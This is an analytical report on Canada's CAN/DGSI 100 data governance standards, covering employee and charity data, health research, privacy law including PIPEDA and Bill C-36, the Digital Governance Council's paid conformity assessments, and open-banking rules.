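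DGSI says the edition expands its guidance on AI, but its public summary gives no details. Dependence on AI models would be a natural subject for that guidance. Two days after DGSI published the edition, the law professor Michael Geist warned that Canada could be denied access to the most capable models (Geist (2026)). Classifying data would not reveal this risk, because a hospital can control all its data and still rely on a foreign company's model to analyze its scans. The hospital could keep a second model ready or run one on its own computers, but it could not secure Canada's access to the best models.

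The public may not have had a chance to comment on the main changes. When the Digital Governance Standards Institute opened the draft for review in November 2024, its announcement highlighted data quality, privacy, lifecycle management and responsible AI, but did not mention an assessment framework or the two kinds of sovereignty. The draft may already have contained both. The Institute's work program lists no later review.

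### Part 6: employees and consent

The 2022 edition of Part 6 covered workplace contact tracing and monitoring. According to a note in the Standards Council of Canada's entry, the standard's principles "may be applied for other uses", although the edition excluded tracing by public health authorities.

For the 2025 edition, DGSI's *Data Governance* (2025) lists pay, web browsing records, recordings, text messages and data from vehicles that employees use. "Employees" includes job applicants, former staff, contractors and volunteers. The aim is for employers to be open about what they collect and why, how long they keep it, and who else receives it.

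The new edition also covers data that machines process. Because the scope includes data "created directly or indirectly" by an employer, it probably covers a productivity score that software calculates from a worker's emails. The scope doesn't address whether the worker may see that score or challenge a decision based on it.

Part 6 considers "the concept and validity of employee consent", but the public descriptions do not explain when consent is valid. DGSI's *Balancing Innovation and Privacy* emphasizes that employees should be "properly informed", but informed consent is not necessarily free. A delivery driver may know exactly what the camera in the van records and still sign the form because they could lose their job if they refuse. Refusing is even harder for a job applicant.

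Consent means most when workers can refuse without consequences, as with a photo for the staff directory. It means little for payroll, because the employer needs the data regardless. For monitoring, limits on the employer would protect workers better than consent would, such as allowing a camera only if it is necessary and no less intrusive measure would work. Part 6 lists minimization among its subjects, so it may well include such limits. Consent still has some value even under pressure, since an employer that has to ask cannot monitor in secret. But workers cannot foresee every later use of their data, such as new software that analyses years of old messages.

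### Parts 5 and 10: health and research

Part 5 gives health organizations a maturity model, a scale they use to rate their data governance, choose a target level and plan how to reach it. According to DGSI, the second edition adds guidance on patient rights, digital identity, staff responsibilities and sharing data across jurisdictions. A low rating can be honest and useful, so people learn little about how well a hospital protects records from its statement that it uses Part 5, unless it also publishes its rating.

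DGSI and the Human Research Standards Organization have jointly published Part 10, on research involving people, as Lexpert's *Digital Governance Standards Institute releases human research data governance standard* reported. The standard applies to public and private bodies that design, conduct, support or oversee such research. They must define who is responsible for data at each stage, meet legal and ethical obligations on consent and security, and make the data traceable so that a reviewer can follow a published result back to the original records. When work began, the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *National Standard for the Governance of Human Research Data* (2022) also listed data ownership and data sovereignty among the planned themes, but the summary of the published standard mentions neither.

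### Part 11: community and human services

INGN's French text of Part 11 is an example of how a part is organized. Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 8 cover governance, collection, storage, use and sharing, roughly following the data through an organization. The verb *doit* ("must") marks a requirement, and *devrait* ("should") marks a recommendation.

A food bank that adopts Part 11 must obtain consent before collecting personal information and explain how to withdraw that consent and when it becomes too late to remove the data. It must encrypt the data, log access to it and remove the permissions of staff who leave. It must normally anonymize data before sharing it, and have a written agreement with the recipient that sets how long the recipient may keep the data. As with employees, consent may not be entirely free, because someone who needs food cannot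 easily refuse.

The wording is not always consistent. Clause 5.4.2 says organizations *should* keep data only as long as necessary, while 6.6.2 says they *must*. Organizations *must* respect Indigenous data sovereignty and Black data governance (4.4.1), but the standard says only that they *should* follow the frameworks that explain how (4.4.3). However, clause 2 lists several of those frameworks, including OCAP, as references whose content counts at least partly as a requirement. An assessor would have to decide which reading applies.

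Clause 6.3.3 also has the flaw that Part 8 is meant to avoid. It requires an organization to record where its data is and which data protection laws apply there, but not who controls the supplier. A charity could write "Toronto, Canadian law" and overlook the supplier's American parent company.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle for small charities, which would need regular audits, staff training and automated backups. The background section says funders who require personal information must consider how to provide the necessary resources. According to the scope, the standard sets requirements for funders, but clauses 4 to 8 do not specifically require them to pay.

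The background section also describes data governance as a foundation for using AI. No clause mentions AI, but the general rules apply to it. Under 5.4.3, for example, a charity that collected case notes to arrange housing could not give them to a software company to train a chatbot unless its clients expressly agreed or the law required it.

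## Privacy law, verification and use by organizations

A charity that gave its case notes to a chatbot developer in that way would fail to conform to Part 11 but would not necessarily break the law. The consequences would depend on whether a statute, a contract or a court had given the standard legal force.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Legislators can write a standard into law by copying its text or by citing its title. Copied text stays the same until they amend it. A citation of one dated edition also stays fixed. If the citation covers future editions, the committee that revises the standard also changes the law.

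A contract is a quicker way to make the standards binding. If a city's software contract requires the supplier to conform to Part 2 and the supplier does not, the city may be able to end the contract or claim damages. Residents whose data leaked usually could not enforce the clause, because they did not sign the contract. The clause should name an edition, because some parts, such as Part 6, have changed subject between editions.

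A standard can also matter in a lawsuit even when no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable organization would have done, and a published standard is one piece of evidence. Either side can cite the defendant's conformity, or lack of it, as evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care, but this doesn't settle the case. The evidence is weaker if few organizations follow the standard, because the standard is then a poor guide to normal practice.

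### The CSA privacy code

Canada's private-sector privacy law grew out of a voluntary standard. CSA Group published its model privacy code in 1996 as a National Standard of Canada. In 2000, Parliament copied the code's ten principles into a schedule of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) and required organizations to comply with them.

The code resembles the parts of CAN/DGSI 100. The catalogue entry for its current version, CSA Group's *Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), describes "minimum requirements" that organizations can tailor to their circumstances and should apply with any relevant legislation in mind. A DGSI standard could become part of the law in the same way.

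But other sections of PIPEDA override parts of the code, including its exceptions to consent, so an organization that followed only CSA's text could break the Act. PIPEDA also treats the word "should" in the code as a recommendation. If Parliament copied the international text of Part 9 on the same terms, clause 4, which contains only recommendations, would not be binding.

### PIPEDA and the matching parts

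Several parts overlap with PIPEDA's duties on accountability, safeguards and consent.

| PIPEDA duty | What the law requires | Closest parts | What an assessor of the standard may not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Name a responsible person and answer for personal information, even when a supplier processes it | 2, 7 and 11 | Whether a particular supplier gives comparable protection |
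| Safeguards | Protect information in proportion to its sensitivity | 1, 2 and 4 | Whether the protection was strong enough for this information |
| Consent | Obtain meaningful consent unless an exception applies | 6 and 11 | Whether people understood what they agreed to |

The last column shows the main reason conforming to the standard does not prove compliance with PIPEDA. PIPEDA's tests depend on the circumstances, and the Privacy Commissioner and the courts apply the Act, not the standard. A private counselling company might encrypt its files and log access, as Part 11 requires, and still protect notes about clients' mental health too weakly. PIPEDA also limits organizations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the customer consents.

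The Act is broader than most individual parts of the standards. For example, it requires an organization to respond when people ask to see and correct their information, and to report a breach that creates a real risk of significant harm. An assessment of security tools against Part 1 would probably not test either duty.

In other respects, the standards cover more than the law does. PIPEDA mainly covers commercial activity, so it usually does not apply when a food bank hands out food. It covers employees only in federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, so it leaves out the staff of a shop in Ontario. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector laws. Parts 6 and 11 may add the most protection in these gaps, but only if the employer or charity chooses to adopt them.

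PIPEDA also allows a federally regulated employer to collect, without consent, the employee data it needs to manage the employment relationship, as long as it informs the employee.

### Privacy reform in December 2026

When the promoters of Part 9 announced it in 2023, they cited the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, a planned replacement for PIPEDA. The government had introduced the act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG. An earlier reform bill, C-11, had died in 2021.

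The third attempt is Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026. The first-reading text, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and repeal the part of PIPEDA that makes the CSA code binding. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm bulletin, explains that the bill codifies PIPEDA's principles and still relies on consent, so the code's ideas would remain in law.

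Bill C-36 has moved slowly. In late August, it was at second reading and had not yet been debated, according to the official record of the bill (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). It was still pending when Parliament returned in September (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). The same session was still running on 3 December (House of Commons of Canada, *Journals No. 178*, 2026), so the bill had not died through prorogation as C-27 did.

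If the bill passes, cabinet will choose when it takes effect. Michael Geist expects this to happen around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). For now, organizations have to comply with PIPEDA.

One reason for the delay may be the regulator. C-36 would give responsibility for private-sector privacy to a new commission that also handles online safety, but a separate bill, C-34, would create that commission (DLA Piper, *Canada tables Bill C-36*). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that C-34, best known for its proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16, had reached a House committee by 5 November, with at least 16 hours of hearings planned from the week of 16 November. An opposition MP cited a government estimate that appointing the regulator and putting rules in place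 would take 12 to 18 months or more.

### What C-36 would change for users of the series

C-36 would require every organization it covers to maintain a privacy management program, including policies on protecting personal information, handling complaints and training staff. The commission could ask to see the program. An organization that had adopted Part 7 or Part 11 would already have some of these documents.

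Under the bill, the lender would also remain accountable for records it transferred to its outside firm, and would have to ensure that the firm gave them equivalent protection. If the firm used the records for its own purposes, such as building a model to sell to other lenders, the bill's full obligations for organizations would apply to it. Part 2 could help the lender manage the relationship, but it could not impose those obligations on a firm that had never agreed to the standard.

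The bill's most direct opportunity for DGSI is a scheme for approving codes of practice and certification programs. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, an entity could seek approval for a code that gives "substantially the same or greater protection" compared with the Act. If DGSI qualified, it might submit one or more parts as a code. A narrow standard such as Part 4, on remote work, would probably not cover enough of the Act by itself.

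Law firms differ on who would give the approval. WeirFoulds names the commission's new privacy division, while Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* names the privacy commissioner within it. The bill's heading "Response by Division" supports WeirFoulds' reading.

Approval would not mean that an organization conforming to the standard complies with the law, either. Bill C-27 had a similar scheme, in sections 76 to 81 according to the Library of Parliament's summary *Bill C-27*, under which following an approved code did not relieve an organization of its legal obligations. C-36 probably does the same in a section headed "For greater certainty", which appears at the same point in its scheme.

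### DGC's four assessments

An organization can ask DGC to check its conformity with the standards. DGC validates plans that the organization has not yet carried out and verifies practices already in place. It offers each service as a review or a more thorough audit. The Digital Governance Council's *SovereignReady Validation and Verification Program* lists the prices and terms.

| Assessment | Price | What DGC examines | What a successful result means |
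|---|---|---|---|
| Validation review | $250 | A self-assessment of the plans | DGC found no significant issues in the plans |
| Validation audit | $750 | Evidence and answers to detailed questions | DGC concludes that the plans plausibly meet the standard |
| Verification review | $250 | A self-assessment of existing practices | DGC found no significant issues in the practices |
| Verification audit | $750 | Evidence and answers to detailed questions | DGC concludes that the practices met the standard |

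Suppose a food bank states in its self-assessment that it closes the accounts of staff who leave. A reviewer might accept that answer. In an audit, DGC could ask for the list of active accounts and discover that someone who left in March can still log in. Even an audit covers only one point in time, so it would miss an account that the food bank forgot to close the following month.

The low price makes the assessments affordable for a small charity, but it also raises doubts about their depth. If an assessor's time cost $150 an hour, $750 would pay for five hours. That might be enough for a food bank with one database, but it would not be enough for a hospital with hundreds of systems unless DGC subsidized the work or limited its scope.

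Three programs use these assessments for the series. The Digital Governance Council's *DataReady Validation and Verification Program* covers Parts 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and its *ImpactReady Validation and Verification Program* covers Part 11. SovereignReady covers only Part 8. None lists Part 5 or Part 10.

SovereignReady began before the new edition of Part 8 was ready, and its page still describes an assessment against the "final draft". DGC examines four areas: control of data, control of daily operations, independence in technology, and management of the related risks. DGC promised organizations that completed the assessment early a free follow-up review once DGSI published the standard. A customer shown one of these statements should check whether it refers to the draft or the July 2026 edition.

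Successful organizations also receive a "Trustmark" to display. The program pages do not explain whether the mark differs between a $250 review of plans and a $750 audit of actual practices. A customer who sees the mark without the accompanying statement may not know how much was checked.

### DGC's interest in the result

DGC charges organizations to assess them against standards that its own division wrote. This gives it a reason to promote those standards, and perhaps to avoid failing paying clients. The incentive to promote the standards comes from DGC's structure, but any assessor paid by its clients may be reluctant to fail them.

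The Digital Governance Council (DGC) has a rule that keeps the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI), its "independent division", out of certification. DGSI also keeps its standards records in a separate folder from certification records. These rules make it harder for an assessor to change a standard to suit a client. Other standards bodies also combine standards writing with certification, including CSA Group, which certifies products.

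The separation is weaker in senior leadership. DGC's executive committee appoints both its chief executive and DGSI's executive director. In May 2024, the chief executive, Keith Jansa, was responsible for DGC's business as a whole and also chaired the Impartiality Committee, which, judging by its name, should guard against bias.

An outside check on the assessors would be a better safeguard. The Standards Council of Canada accredits DGSI to write standards, but that accreditation doesn't cover DGC's work as a verifier, and the three program pages mention none that does. A customer that wants more independence could hire another auditor, since the texts of the standards are free.

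### Adopters and contributors

The Digital Governance Council's pages don't name any organization that has adopted a part of the series or passed an assessment against one. The three program pages describe only the services. *A New Program to Advance Trustworthy Data Governance*, which launched ImpactReady, names no client, and the news page *Validation and Verification* announces new programs without naming anyone who has completed one.

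The lack of names in DGC's publicity does not prove that nobody uses the standards, since an organization can adopt one without telling DGC, and a city could cite one in a tender that never appears on these pages. It is weak evidence that DGC has few well-known clients, because DGC would have good reason to advertise them. The Digital Governance Council page on GitHub links to a list of "Public Statements", which would be a sensible place to check an organization's claim.

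In its 2024 US application, DGSI listed many organizations that had contributed to its standards, including the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat, Interac and the Hospital for Sick Children. The list covers all of DGSI's standards, so it does not show who worked on this series. DGSI also noted that agreeing to be listed did not mean supporting the application. The list is not evidence that the Privacy Commissioner accepts conformity to Part 2 as compliance with PIPEDA, or that the hospital uses Part 1.

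Other evidence also does not show that organizations follow the standards. Navdeep Bains's welcome for Part 2 endorsed it but did not order federal departments to follow it. The 23 organizations that helped test the specifications behind Part 7 did so as research, before the standard existed. ISO and IEC adopted Part 9 as a text to publish, not as rules for their own data. Coverage such as Charity eNews' *Protecting People, Powering Progress*, which told charities about Part 11, shows only that DGSI publicized the standard.

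### The US application

In August 2024, DGSI asked the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to recognize it as a standard setter for open banking, in which customers let other companies use their bank data. Recognition would have allowed companies to use DGSI's standards to help them comply with the bureau's data-sharing rule, without requiring them to do so.

DGSI cited Parts 2, 4 and 9 as relevant standards it had already issued. It cited subclauses 4.2 and 4.3 of Part 9, which cover access limits and data ownership, as support for secure connections to financial data and as an alternative to screen scraping. It also listed Part 11, then unfinished, as a future safeguard against risky data collection, although that standard is about social services. DGSI cited these standards to support its own request, so the citations do not show that a US bank or regulator used the series.

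The CFPB invited comments until 18 November 2024. As of August 2026, its page *Applications for open banking standard setter recognition* still showed no decision on DGSI's application. The bureau granted the other applicant on that page, Financial Data Exchange, recognition until January 2030, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

Recognition might not have helped the existing parts much. The bureau told Financial Data Exchange that standards from before its recognition would not count automatically, though Financial Data Exchange's board could approve them again. On the same terms, DGSI would have had to approve Parts 2, 4 and 9 again.

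### Canada's open-banking rules

Canada's new open-banking law, the *Consumer-Driven Banking Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), gives force to a private standard, much as PIPEDA did. Under the Act, which became law in March, a credit union that wants accreditation must satisfy the Bank of Canada that it complies with a technical standard, which a body designated by the finance minister will set. The accreditation provisions were not yet in force in late April.

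Those provisions do not mention CAN/DGSI 100. Neither does the explanation of the technical-standard rules published with draft regulations in June, in Canada Gazette's *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026). The government had not yet designated the standards body, but said the body should be "meaningfully Canadian", with open governance and independent decision-making, and that the standard should be secure and interoperable.

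DGSI could argue that it meets the first two conditions. But the law calls for a single technical standard for exchanging financial data between institutions' systems, and the CAN/DGSI 100 series mostly covers how an organization governs data. If DGSI sought the role, its separate open finance standard, CAN/DGSI 110-1, would be a more natural starting point, though it covers the customer's experience and would still need technical rules for connecting the systems.
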